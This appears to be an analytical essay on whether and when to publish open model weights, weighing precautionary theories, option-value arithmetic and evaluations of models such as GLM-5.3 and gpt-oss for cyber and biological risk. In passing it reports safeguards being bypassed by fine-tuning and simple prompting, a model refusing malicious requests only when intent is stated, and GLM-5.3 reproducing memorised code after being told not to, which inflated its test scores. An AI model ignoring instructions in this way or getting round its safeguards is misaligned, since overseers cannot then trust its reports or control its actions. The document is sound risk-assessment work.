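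Taleb and colleagues contrast nuclear power with genetically modified crops to show where their principle applies. They accept cost-benefit analysis for nuclear power because, although a reactor accident can be terrible, experts have studied the risks and the damage from a small number of reactors stays local. They would severely limit modified crops because the crops can spread uncontrollably and interbreed with wild plants until nobody can separate them, and because most people eat products made from them. They dismiss the claim that the crops prevent famine, comparing it to recommending Russian roulette as a way out of poverty.

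Sunstein's remark that the example has aged badly doesn't fully answer them. They hold that surviving a risk so far doesn't prove it safe, any more than it does in Russian roulette. That is right about small risks, but decades without disaster are good evidence against large ones. If a technology had a 10 per cent chance of causing ruin every year, there would be only a 4 per cent chance of getting through 30 years unharmed. With a yearly chance of 0.1 per cent, the figure would be about 97 per cent, so surviving that long is almost no evidence against a risk that small.

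### Whether open weights can cause ruin

Published weights resemble genetically modified crops in that they spread and change, and nobody can recall them. But more copies don't necessarily mean more harm, because a downloaded model usually sits on a computer until someone uses it, and most uses affect only a few people.

Whether one published model can cause ruin depends mainly on what it helps people do. Fraud can devastate individual victims, but society can recover. A cyberattack can do more damage because so many organisations use the same software, though people can usually restore computers. A contagious disease spreads by itself, so a single person who used a model to create one would endanger everyone. Yet even a disease that killed tens of millions of people would not count as ruin in the strictest sense, which is human extinction. Under that definition, the ruin argument applies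 to very few models. A looser definition would cover more models, but it would make the claim that no benefit could compensate for the loss less convincing.

The figure of 63 per cent over 100 releases also assumes, wrongly, that the releases are independent. Models of similar ability tend to share weaknesses and run into the same obstacles. In the extreme case, they all succeed or fail together. If there is a 1 per cent chance that models at a given level are good enough for an attacker to cause ruin, and a 99 per cent chance that they all fail because the laboratory work is too difficult, the chance of ruin after 100 releases is still 1 per cent. An attacker who already has one suitable model gains little from another of equal capability.

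Counting new levels of ability, rather than individual releases, would give a more accurate estimate of the total risk. If five successive levels each carried an independent 1 per cent chance of ruin, the total would be about 5 per cent. A developer about to publish the most capable open model yet should therefore be the most cautious, because that release adds a new risk, while releasing a close equivalent of an existing model adds much less.

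The weights remain available while people invent better tools and learn new ways to use them, so one release can create a risk that recurs every year. A 1 per cent annual chance of catastrophe would come to about 18 per cent over 20 years if nothing changed. Better defences could reduce the annual risk, but the developer, unlike a gambler, couldn't end it by deciding to stop. This is the most persuasive use of the ruin formula against open release, and it doesn't require a long series of reckless releases.

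Taleb and colleagues prefer to remove the source of a danger, and they distrust new interventions whose side effects might create further systemic risks. Not publishing a model's weights fits that advice well.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2019) considers a danger that might call for much more intervention. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and people cannot put a drawn ball back.

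Nuclear weapons could have been such a ball, but they require plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. The physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, would have wanted to keep this secret. But to persuade colleagues not to publish related work, he would have had to explain why, which would have spread the idea. Others would eventually have discovered it anyway.

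Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from committing terrible crimes, no global institution can reliably stop states from doing so, and people's motives vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. Devastation means harm at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population (over a billion people today) or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. Bostrom thinks it would be unreasonable to feel confident that the hypothesis is false, but he doesn't claim that it is true.

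The paper distinguishes four ways for a technology to make the world vulnerable. The last column of the table lists how each might apply to open weights.

| Type | How devastation comes about | Bostrom's example | Possible counterpart for open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Nuclear bombs made from glass, metal and a battery | A model guides a small, semi-skilled team through making a pandemic pathogen |
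| 2a | Powerful actors have an incentive to use a devastating ability | A nuclear first strike that is safe for the attacker | Publication adds little, since major powers can obtain such models privately |
| 2b | Many people each gain from doing slight damage | Much worse global warming | Millions of users exploit a shared system until it fails |
| 0 | A hidden danger causes devastation by accident | A physics experiment destroys the planet | Copies of a model escape control because of a flaw that no test revealed |

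Open release most directly affects type 1 because it gives more people a dangerous ability. An attack doesn't have to be very easy to threaten civilisation if it is destructive enough. Bostrom imagines a semi-skilled team of five that can produce one nuclear bomb after a year's work. Civilisation might survive that, since most cities would escape. If the same effort produced a disease that could kill billions, one successful team would be enough to devastate civilisation.

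The ruin formula fits these users better than it fits releases. Suppose a million people have the skill and materials to carry out an attack with a model's help, and one person in a million would want to. If their motives are independent, the chance that at least one would try is again about 63 per cent. If only 300 people could do it, the chance is 0.03 per cent. The danger therefore depends heavily on how many people need only the model's help to carry out an attack.

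Deterrence doesn't solve this problem, because some attackers don't care about being caught. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people with such motives might reduce the risk from type 1 technologies by only 5 or 10 per cent. We don't know whether a new weapon would let one person kill a million people or everyone, and in the worst cases one remaining attacker is enough.

Bostrom rejects a general halt to technology as unrealistic and disastrous in itself, but recommends slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, which he calls differential technological development. An example would be withholding a capable model while defenders use it to repair software or improve disease monitoring. He regards censorship as at best a stopgap, because others rediscover ideas. Model weights are easier to keep back than the secret in the nuclear story, because a rival can't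 reproduce them from an idea alone and has to train a model or steal one. But withholding a model gains only a few months if equally capable open models follow within that time.

Bostrom argues that a general solution to type 1 dangers would require extremely effective preventive policing. He describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI systems analyse the recordings, and officers respond to suspicious behaviour. It would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1 per cent of world output. The world would also need strong global governance where states might refuse to control their own citizens or face incentives to attack each other. Both would take years to build, so waiting until the danger is obvious could be too late.

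### Concentrated power as another kind of ruin

These remedies could themselves be catastrophic. Bostrom acknowledges that universal surveillance could protect a despotic regime from rebellion, and that a world government would be a single point of failure. If a harmful ideology took hold in it, there might be no rival society left to show that people could live differently. AI could make such a regime harder to remove. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes how a state with a monopoly on the most powerful AI might establish an "unshakable totalitarian regime", and how rivals might attack its data centres to prevent this.

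A tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow would count as a catastrophe under most of these theories. It would violate Jonas's axiom about the essence of humanity, few people could accept it, which meets Gardiner's third condition, and it would be permanent, as ruin is. Supporters of open weights can therefore use strong precaution too, by arguing that keeping the best models closed risks a permanent concentration of power. If both dangers are realistic, a rule that forbids any chance of ruin doesn't help in choosing between them, and the paralysis objection applies again in the cases where strong precaution was supposed to be most useful.

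But publishing weights only partly defends against that danger. According to *Superintelligence Strategy*, a country's future power will depend on how many AI chips it has as well as how capable its systems are. A state or company with most of the chips could run far more copies of a published model than its rivals and keep an even better model for itself. Open weights would still make it harder for a few companies to decide who may use AI at all.

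The two dangers also differ in how much warning they give. An attacker who has downloaded a model may give none, whereas a company or government usually gathers power over years, by buying chips, signing contracts or weakening the institutions that could restrain it. Other people can observe much of this, and a developer who has kept a model private can still publish it in response. That option would be of little use once the regime controlled the developer, so a policy of withholding weights needs people outside the developer who can see what it is doing with its most capable models and can object.

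## Whether waiting before an irreversible release is worth its cost

A developer who keeps a model private today can still publish it next month, and economists have a way to value that option. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher explained it in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), where they compared developing a natural area with preserving it. If the owners preserve it this year and then learn that it would be more valuable developed, they lose a year's income. If they develop it and then learn that it was more valuable wild, they cannot restore it. Arrow and Fisher showed that people who weigh only the expected costs and benefits of developing now will develop too readily, because they ignore the value of being able to decide later with better information.

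Option value is the value of being able to learn more before making an irreversible release. It favours caution even for people who are not averse to risk, so it doesn't depend on Jonas's heuristics of fear or on maximin. Sunstein's Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle rests on the same idea. But option value is sometimes too small to justify the delay.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer has finished a model and is planning the next year as two half-years. Once the weights are public, nobody can withdraw them, and the model brings a benefit of 10 in each half-year. With probability *p*, the model is dangerous and also causes harm of 100 in each half-year that it is public.

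Publishing now has an expected value of 20 − 200*p*, which is positive whenever *p* is below 10 per cent. At 8 per cent the expected value is 4, so the release would pass a simple cost-benefit test.

If half a year of testing would show for certain whether the model is dangerous, a developer who waits loses the first half-year's benefit and publishes in the second only if the model is safe. Waiting therefore has an expected value of 10(1 − *p*). When *p* is 8 per cent, this is 9.2, more than twice the value of publishing now. Waiting is better whenever *p* is above about 5.3 per cent. Below that, the model is so likely to be safe that waiting loses more expected benefit than it prevents in expected harm.

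The gain comes from what the developer learns by waiting. If the developer waited, learned nothing and published anyway, one half-year of publication at 8 per cent would be worth 10 − 8, or 2. Learning the truth first raises this to 9.2, so the option value is 7.2. Waiting also means giving up the first half-year of publication, which was worth 2, so the net gain is 5.2.

Changing one assumption at a time changes the answer:

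| Assumption | Publish now | Wait half a year | Values at *p* = 8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing reveals the truth | 20 − 200*p* | 10(1 − *p*) | 4 against 9.2 |
| Testing catches half of all dangerous models, with no false alarms | 20 − 200*p* | 10 − 55*p* | 4 against 5.6 |
| Testing reveals nothing | 20 − 200*p* | 10 − 100*p* | 4 against 2 |
| A rival publishes an equivalent model in the second half-year anyway | 10 − 100*p* | 0 | 2 against 0 |

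The tests don't have to be very good for waiting to be worthwhile. At 8 per cent, they only have to catch more than about 28 per cent of dangerous models. If they would catch none, waiting only postpones the benefit of a release worth making, and after half a year the developer would have no new reason to make one that isn't.

The last row shows what the developer's choice adds to what would happen anyway. The rival's model brings the same benefit and danger in the second half-year, so the developer can affect only the first half-year, and the test result is useless. With *p* at 8 per cent, publishing is better. If *p* were above 10 per cent, the developer should still hold back to avoid half a year of danger.

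The rival might also decide not to publish after seeing a test result. At 8 per cent, a developer should wait after all if it thinks there is more than about a 28 per cent chance that a clear finding of danger would lead the rival to hold back. The argument that somebody else will publish anyway is therefore weaker for developers who share their findings.

These numbers are invented, and the break-even point depends on them. If a dangerous model did 1,000 units of harm per half-year instead of 100, waiting for a conclusive test would be better at any probability of danger above about 0.5 per cent. So a developer can't settle the question by deciding that the model is probably safe. The answer depends more on whether there is anything to find out before release and whether others will publish in the meantime.

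Waiting also gives other people time to prepare, a benefit the example leaves out. Suppose *p* is 12 per cent, and half a year of repairs to vulnerable software would halve the harm. The first half-year of publication is then worth 10 − 12, or −2, and the second is worth 10 − 6, or 4. Publishing now yields 2, while publishing after half a year yields 4, even though nobody has learned whether the model is dangerous. Waiting brings this gain only if defenders can make the repairs without the published weights, for instance because they have early access to the model or a closed one that is just as good.

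### Learning by waiting and learning by use

Two economic models of how fast to adopt AI give different advice because they make different assumptions about learning. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman model a technology that speeds up productivity growth in the sectors that adopt it but may cause a disaster, in which case some sectors can't return to their previous technology. They assume that people grow more confident as time passes without a disaster, regardless of how much they use the technology. Since adopting slowly doesn't reduce what people learn, the best policy is to start slowly and speed up later.

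Acemoglu and Lensman also find that a technology which improves faster should sometimes spread more slowly. This is true when the possible damage is large and proportional to the technology's productivity, so a more powerful version would do more harm. Companies that don't pay for all of that harm will adopt the technology too quickly if left to themselves.

Joshua Gans argues in *How Learning about Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024) that if people discover harms mainly by using AI, slower adoption also slows discovery. He concludes that this generally favours faster adoption, more strongly when people can reverse the adoption, because they can then act on what they discover.

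In the earlier example, with *p* at 8 per cent, releasing the model now is better than waiting only if the release can be reversed. Suppose the developer could put the model into use, learn within half a year whether it was dangerous, and withdraw it if so. The first half-year would be worth 10 − 100*p* and the second 10(1 − *p*), a total of 11.2, compared with 9.2 from waiting for a conclusive test. If the developer published the weights instead, the total would be only 4, because the harm would continue even after the danger was known.

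Neither economic model covers the publication of weights, and both apply poorly to it. Acemoglu and Lensman's gradual adoption requires someone who can control the pace. A government can tell banks and hospitals not to use a published model yet, but it can't keep the file from a criminal. Gans's argument for speed is about using AI, and a developer can let people use a model by selling access to it. The two papers reach different conclusions about AI in general, but both give some support to a period of closed use before publishing a model that might be dangerous.

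Use of a closed model doesn't reveal what modified copies can do, so a developer who wants to find out must have testers modify the model in private. But a few testers will think of fewer modifications than the public will.

### GPT-2, published in four steps

OpenAI tried a gradual release in 2019 with GPT-2, a model that could write passable paragraphs. In February the company announced the model but published only its smallest version, with 124 million parameters, because it feared people would use the largest to mass-produce fake news and spam. It published larger versions in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November.

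Each step was irreversible, but OpenAI could watch what people did with a weaker model before publishing a stronger one. It also used the time between releases for research with outside groups. Readers in a Cornell University survey gave text from the full model a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10 and text from the next largest model 6.72, so releasing the full model seemed unlikely to change much. OpenAI reported in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

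By then the delay offered very little protection. In August, two researchers from Brown University had published a copy of about the same size, trained with roughly $50,000 of cloud computing. From that point, the last row of the table described OpenAI's situation.

The fact that GPT-2 is harmless by today's standards doesn't show that the caution was silly. At a 5 or 10 per cent chance of danger, most models that a developer holds back will turn out to have been safe, and the delay can still have been the right choice. A better criticism is that nine months was a long time to withhold a model that two researchers could reproduce so cheaply. Copying a leading model now costs far more, so a developer has to consider how close its actual competitors are.

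### How far open models trail the closed frontier

In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that the best open models were four to seven months behind closed ones in cyber capabilities. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* matches each open model with a closed one that performs about as well and counts the months between their release dates. For most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months.

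The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher. Their difficulty ranges from work for a data analyst to work for someone with over ten years in security. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. The higher figure comes from simulated attacks on whole networks. One of these has 32 steps, involves about 20 computers and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far there as Opus 4.5, released in November 2025.

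AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has fewer such simulations. The simulations also have no human defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so completing one doesn't mean that a model could break into a well-guarded company. But AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, and thinks it slightly underestimated them.

Other estimates of the lag are similar. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also matched GLM-5.2's cyber capabilities with those of Opus 4.6, a lag of four months. Lyptus Research, which measures how long a task would take a human, put open models about 5.7 months behind, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. In October, Barry's *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*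 reported a calculation by the research group Epoch AI that the stronger GLM-5.3, released in August, scored at the level the closed frontier had reached six to seven months earlier.

The groups use different tests, so these figures don't show that the gap narrowed until July and then widened. The gap also depends on which ability is measured. For general capability, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. Models small enough to run on a home computer take longer to match the frontier, but still do so within a year.

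Open models lag behind similar closed models by months, so their developers can learn from experience with the closed ones. This is the free information that proactionaries count on. It is only partly reassuring, because closed developers block some misuse, ban some users and don't offer their most dangerous models to everyone. A few months without serious harm from a closed model may therefore not predict the same for an open one.

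The lag between closed and open models gives defenders time to prepare, which is why AISI measures it. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could build complete cyberattacks without human help, to a group of trusted organisations through Project Glasswing. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that these organisations used the model to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. An open developer who delays release gives defenders more time. If the lag is already six months, another two weeks adds little, but another three months would extend it by half.

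To judge whether a rival is about to publish an equivalent model, a developer has to compare its model with other open models rather than measure its lag behind closed ones. In August 2026, GLM-5.3 was well ahead of other open models at building attacks. It scored 54.4 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of turning software flaws into working attacks, while its closest open competitor in general ability, Moonshot's Kimi K3, scored 32.2. In July, American and British government testers had found that Kimi K3 couldn't achieve the most serious kind of break-in on any of the benchmark's 41 tasks, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article in the newsletter The Batch. The best closed models, with their safeguards off, achieved it on an average of 20 tasks.

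So Z.ai couldn't argue in August that withholding GLM-5.3 would achieve nothing because the same capability was already available. But its lead might not have lasted long. GLM-5.2, which came out two months before Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, had scored 24.4 per cent on the same test, and Z.ai made the whole improvement by training the same underlying model further. A competitor with a good model of its own could perhaps do the same within half a year.

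### Z.ai's delay of GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and said it would publish the weights in about two weeks, after completing security assessments and strengthening safeguards. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Baptista and Chen of Reuters that this was, to Wagner's knowledge, the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as the reason for such a delay.

The company had trained the model to find software flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. The model card, *GLM-5.3*, says that cyber capability "developed faster than we expected". The model was slightly better than Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5 at finding and confirming flaws, scoring 84.5 per cent against 83.8 on the CyberGym test, but much worse at exploiting them. In another test, it built working attacks for 130 of 869 flaws in six hours, compared with 247 for Mythos 5.

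During the delay, selected security partners evaluated the model in controlled settings. Z.ai called this "a staged approach to release" in a post that traeai quotes. It also offered to scan open-source projects for flaws and launched OpenVuln, which *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) describes as a service for checking code with GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that Z.ai's models had by then found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity.

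It is harder to establish what the assessments found, because the model card for the public weights reports no results from them. Its scores for finding and exploiting flaws are the same as those Z.ai announced on 14 August, before the two weeks of testing. The company may still have changed the weights in the meantime, but nothing in the card indicates that anyone made the model less capable of attacks.

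Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai announced new safeguards, including systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and training to make the model reject malicious tasks. Z.ai also said that only verified users would get the most sensitive cyber functions. Of these safeguards, only the refusal training is part of the file that people download. Z.ai acknowledged, according to Axios, that it couldn't control how people modify or use the model after publication.

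The model's weights were released on 25 August after an eleven-day delay, about three days earlier than promised, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*, a technical note from early September. The model's Hugging Face page has since recorded about 410,000 downloads in a single month and 37 compressed versions.

On 29 September, Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic reported that simple techniques had got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time in simulated tests, but had failed against Claude models with safeguards. The researchers concluded that the release had significantly increased the cyber capabilities available to malicious actors, though they accepted that defenders could benefit too. By then the US government's testers at CAISI had called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open model.

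Anthropic sells closed models, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the security company Irregular got a similar result with the officially released weights. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that Irregular gave the model 13 attack scenarios based on real incidents. GLM-5.3 refused none of them and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model.

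Anthropic's comparison with Claude is of limited use here because it concerns safeguards. Even if Z.ai had used the delay to teach the model to refuse as reliably as Claude does, further training could have removed the refusals. To make the released model safer for good, Z.ai would have had to change what the model could do. Since all of the improvement over GLM-5.2 came from the later stage of training, Z.ai could in principle have repeated that stage without the practice in finding and exploiting flaws. That would have taken longer than eleven days and might have made the model worse at ordinary programming.

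In the worked example, with an 8 per cent chance that the model was dangerous, waiting two weeks out of the year lost only about 0.15 in value, while catching a dangerous model before publication would have prevented a loss of more than 170. The assessments would therefore have justified the delay if, when the model was dangerous, they had a little more than a 1 in 100 chance of detecting the danger and stopping the release.

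It is doubtful whether any test result would have stopped the release. Waiting for results has option value only if some possible result would change the decision, and Z.ai announced roughly when it would publish before its partners had finished testing. It may have had a private rule about which findings would make it stop. If it didn't, the delay gave defenders a short head start but had almost no option value, however careful the tests were. A developer could avoid this doubt by stating in advance what result would keep the weights private. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an MIT Technology Review article, reports that many experts favour a staged release that begins with closed access and opens up as the model proves safe, and that some would require it. Z.ai began with closed access but opened up on schedule.

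Even well-designed tests can mislead, in either direction. Irregular also tested whether GLM-5.3 could find flaws that the testers had planted in open-source code. In about 80 per cent of the successful attempts they examined, the model had drawn on its memory of the original code, which could help it notice what had changed. An evaluator who counted only correct answers would overestimate its ability to find flaws in unfamiliar software. Pogorelec reports that the model also repeatedly reproduced remembered code after the testers told it not to. Both problems are hard to spot without reading through what the model did, which takes time.

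By 6 October, more than a month after the weights were released, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that the AI researcher Nathan Lambert thought this weakened the case for banning open models. The absence of attributed attacks is evidence against the most alarming predictions, such as a wave of disasters within weeks. It is weaker evidence about ordinary crime, because victims seldom know which model an attacker used, and criminals may need months to work a new tool into their operations.

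People could probably have learned some of what they now know about GLM-5.3 before its weights were published. On 29 October, Epoch AI reported that the model could turn repairs to the Firefox browser into attacks on it. Firefox's developers publish a repair in the source code before users receive the update, and an attacker who studies the repair can work out the flaw behind it. The model built working attacks against six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Testers could presumably have run the same experiment through Z.ai's service while the weights were still private. Browser makers would then have had a chance to shorten the gap between repair and update before anyone could download the model.

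## How likely and how large the harm from open models is

The value of waiting to release a model depends on how likely the model is to be dangerous and how much harm it would do if it were. Both figures have so far been invented, but researchers have measured some of the factors that determine them. They know much more about cyberattacks, which happen every day, than about biological weapons, which could cause far larger losses.

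### Marginal risk

Early warnings about open models often showed that a model could produce something dangerous, such as an accurate description of a pathogen, and stopped there. Kapoor and colleagues replied in 2024 that the same description might be on Wikipedia. What matters, they argued, is marginal risk, the risk that open models add to what closed models and older tools such as web search already make possible. They adapted a method from computer security and proposed six steps for analysing any particular kind of misuse:

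1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out, how, and with what resources.
2. Estimate how large the risk already is without open models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk, given those defences.
5. Consider how easily people could defend themselves against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They compared seven earlier studies of misuse with this list and found that only one covered every step adequately. They concluded that the other six could not by themselves show that open models had made society less safe, but did not conclude that those studies were wrong.

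They also worked through two cases, which show that the framework doesn't automatically favour openness. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers had used such tools for years, defenders could use the new ones too, and nobody had evidence of criminals using open models for this purpose. They judged the marginal risk considerable for sexual images of people who haven't consented. Older tools already did a lot of damage (one Telegram bot had produced over 100,000 such images), but an open image model can run on a phone and lets someone with no particular skill depict a person they know.

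For most kinds of misuse, the paper concluded that nobody had done the research, though supporters of open release sometimes treat it as showing that the risks are small. Its low rating for software flaws assumed, as the sixth step made explicit, that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that the balance between attack and defence wouldn't change dramatically as models improved. By 2026 both assumptions needed checking again.

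Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework doesn't weigh risks against benefits and can't deal with dangers nobody has thought of. The choice of baseline is a further problem. Zhang notes that analysts need a shared baseline to compare their results but often struggle to establish one. Suppose each new open model makes some attack 10 per cent more likely than the previous model did. Every developer can truthfully report a small marginal risk, but after ten releases the attack is 2.6 times as likely as it was at the start. A developer who compares a model only with its latest open rival will miss this cumulative increase, so someone also has to compare each model with a fixed baseline, such as the tools available in 2024.

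The first step is also easy to neglect. Zhang proposes describing an attacker by technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time, because a test's results are of little use unless we know which attackers it represents. Of the two most informative studies of biological risk, one followed beginners working alone and the other considered hypothetical experts with a budget of millions of dollars.

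### Beginners in a biology laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial of 153 beginners recruited around Boston in the summer of 2025. Most were undergraduates, and all had little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks, they could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. In these sessions, 77 randomly chosen participants could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. The other 76 had only the internet.

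Each person worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a type of virus not known to cause disease, and measuring RNA. The staff gave them goals but no instructions, and they had to pick the right materials from an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three central tasks (cells, DNA and virus), which was the study's main outcome, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with AI either cutting a beginner's chance of success to about a quarter or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

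The range is so wide because hardly anyone succeeded. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting even a doubling of the odds of success, so the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that AI had no effect.

Other measurements suggest a modest benefit. Hong and colleagues combined the results for all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result. They also divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps. For 21 of these steps, the share of people who reached them was higher with AI than without. In the cell-growing task, 69 per cent succeeded with AI and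 55 per cent without, and the AI users succeeded about six days sooner.

AI seems to have helped people more with starting the work than with finishing it. In the DNA task, the models often gave participants wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and a beginner had no way of noticing these errors. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Between the second week and the last, the people with AI became less convinced that it was helping, while the people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

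These results are hard to reconcile with models' scores on written tests. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models now outperform PhD-level experts at answering open-ended questions in biology and chemistry, writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts write the test questions and know what to ask, whereas a beginner doesn't know what to ask next or whether the answer is right. If so, a high score overstates how much a model would help a beginner, though perhaps not how much it would help a trained biologist with bad intentions.

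The trial can't show how risky later models will be. Some of the obstacles were mistakes by the models that newer models may not make. The participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40 per cent of those with access to it never showed a model a picture of their work. People will get better at using models, and companies will build tools that need less skill. Hong and colleagues say their results may not be suitable as an estimate of worst-case risk.

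In other respects the trial was easier than a real attack would be. The participants didn't have to set up a laboratory or obtain materials without attracting attention, or join the separate tasks into one project. The average beginner may also be the wrong person to study, because an attack needs only one capable person who wants to carry it out. Five people completed the central tasks with only the internet.

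### OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released the open model gpt-oss in August 2025, it studied what a much better-equipped attacker could do with it. It assumed the attacker had strong technical skills and millions of dollars' worth of computing, but not the means to build such a model from scratch. Developers of open models had usually reported how often their models refused dangerous requests. Refusal rates are a poor measure of an open model's risk, since people can train it to stop refusing. OpenAI instead trained private copies of gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cyberattacks (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*).

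The extra training removed nearly all refusals without making the model less capable in general. Even so, on OpenAI's tests the altered copies did worse overall than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed below its "High" level of capability. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives beginners meaningful help in creating known biological threats. On tests by SecureBio, a nonprofit, the altered copies did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1, an open model, with web browsing.

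Wallace and colleagues concluded that publishing gpt-oss would add at most a little to the biological capabilities available from open models, because on most of the biology tests some open model already scored about as well. They write that this contributed to the decision to publish. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) adds that the company's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and agreed that the model hadn't reached the High level in either field.

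This is a much better way to estimate marginal risk than counting refusals. The comparison probably exaggerated what gpt-oss added, because the team didn't give the rival models the same training. But OpenAI was judging its own product, and it tested the model with the tools of August 2025, while the weights will still be available when better tools exist. Comparing a release with existing open models also has the problem of the moving baseline described above. A gain of 3 to 5 points is small for one release, but the gains would add up if every release added as much.

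### What open models can do in cyberattacks

Testers can measure a model's skill at cyberattacks by having it attempt something close to the real task. CAISI's July 2026 *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* rated GLM-5.2 as probably the most capable open model at its release, though well behind the best closed models. CAISI gave the models 41 known flaws in the software that runs programs inside the Chrome browser and measured how far each got towards a working attack. GLM-5.2 earned 21 per cent of the available points, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 earned 41 per cent, and Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview earned 57 per cent. On a separate set of 285 hard hacking puzzles, GLM-5.2 solved 39 per cent and GPT-5.5 solved 71 per cent.

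Whether GLM-5.2 refused a request depended heavily on how the person phrased it. It refused most of 30 requests with an openly malicious purpose but none of ten tasks that asked it to develop an attack without saying why. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models did. CAISI measured only whether the model answered and in how much detail, not whether the answers were correct, so its assessment shows that GLM-5.2 is more willing to discuss dangerous biology but not whether it could help anyone do it.

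Open models improved quickly over the rest of the year. Later in July, UK AISI and CAISI (2026) jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on the simulated 32-step network attack used to test GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2, and finished the attack in one of ten attempts. The testers concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone had given it a way in.

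Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that Moonshot cut hacking data before releasing the weights of the next version, and that the company says it reduced the model's hacking skills. The precaution may have made the model less dangerous than it would otherwise have been, but the version released in November was still good at hacking. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that it did about as well as Claude Mythos 5, the closed model Anthropic released in June, on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. No open model had reached that level before, although neither model could complete AISI's hardest network.

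The price of an attack also matters, because a criminal can try many targets. AISI estimated in July that one long run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's open V4-Pro. V4-Pro didn't get as far, but an attacker looking for any badly defended company may prefer about seventy attempts with V4-Pro to one with Opus for the same money.

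### Recorded misuse of open and closed models

Attackers do use these abilities. The database *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) lists 289 published reports of cyberattacks since 2023 in which somebody stated or credibly suspected that the attackers used AI. There were 5 in 2023, 27 in 2024, 80 in 2025 and 177 in 2026 up to 17 November. AI's role has also grown. None of the 2024 reports describe AI carrying out part of the attack itself, but 13 of the 2025 reports and 79 of the 2026 reports do.

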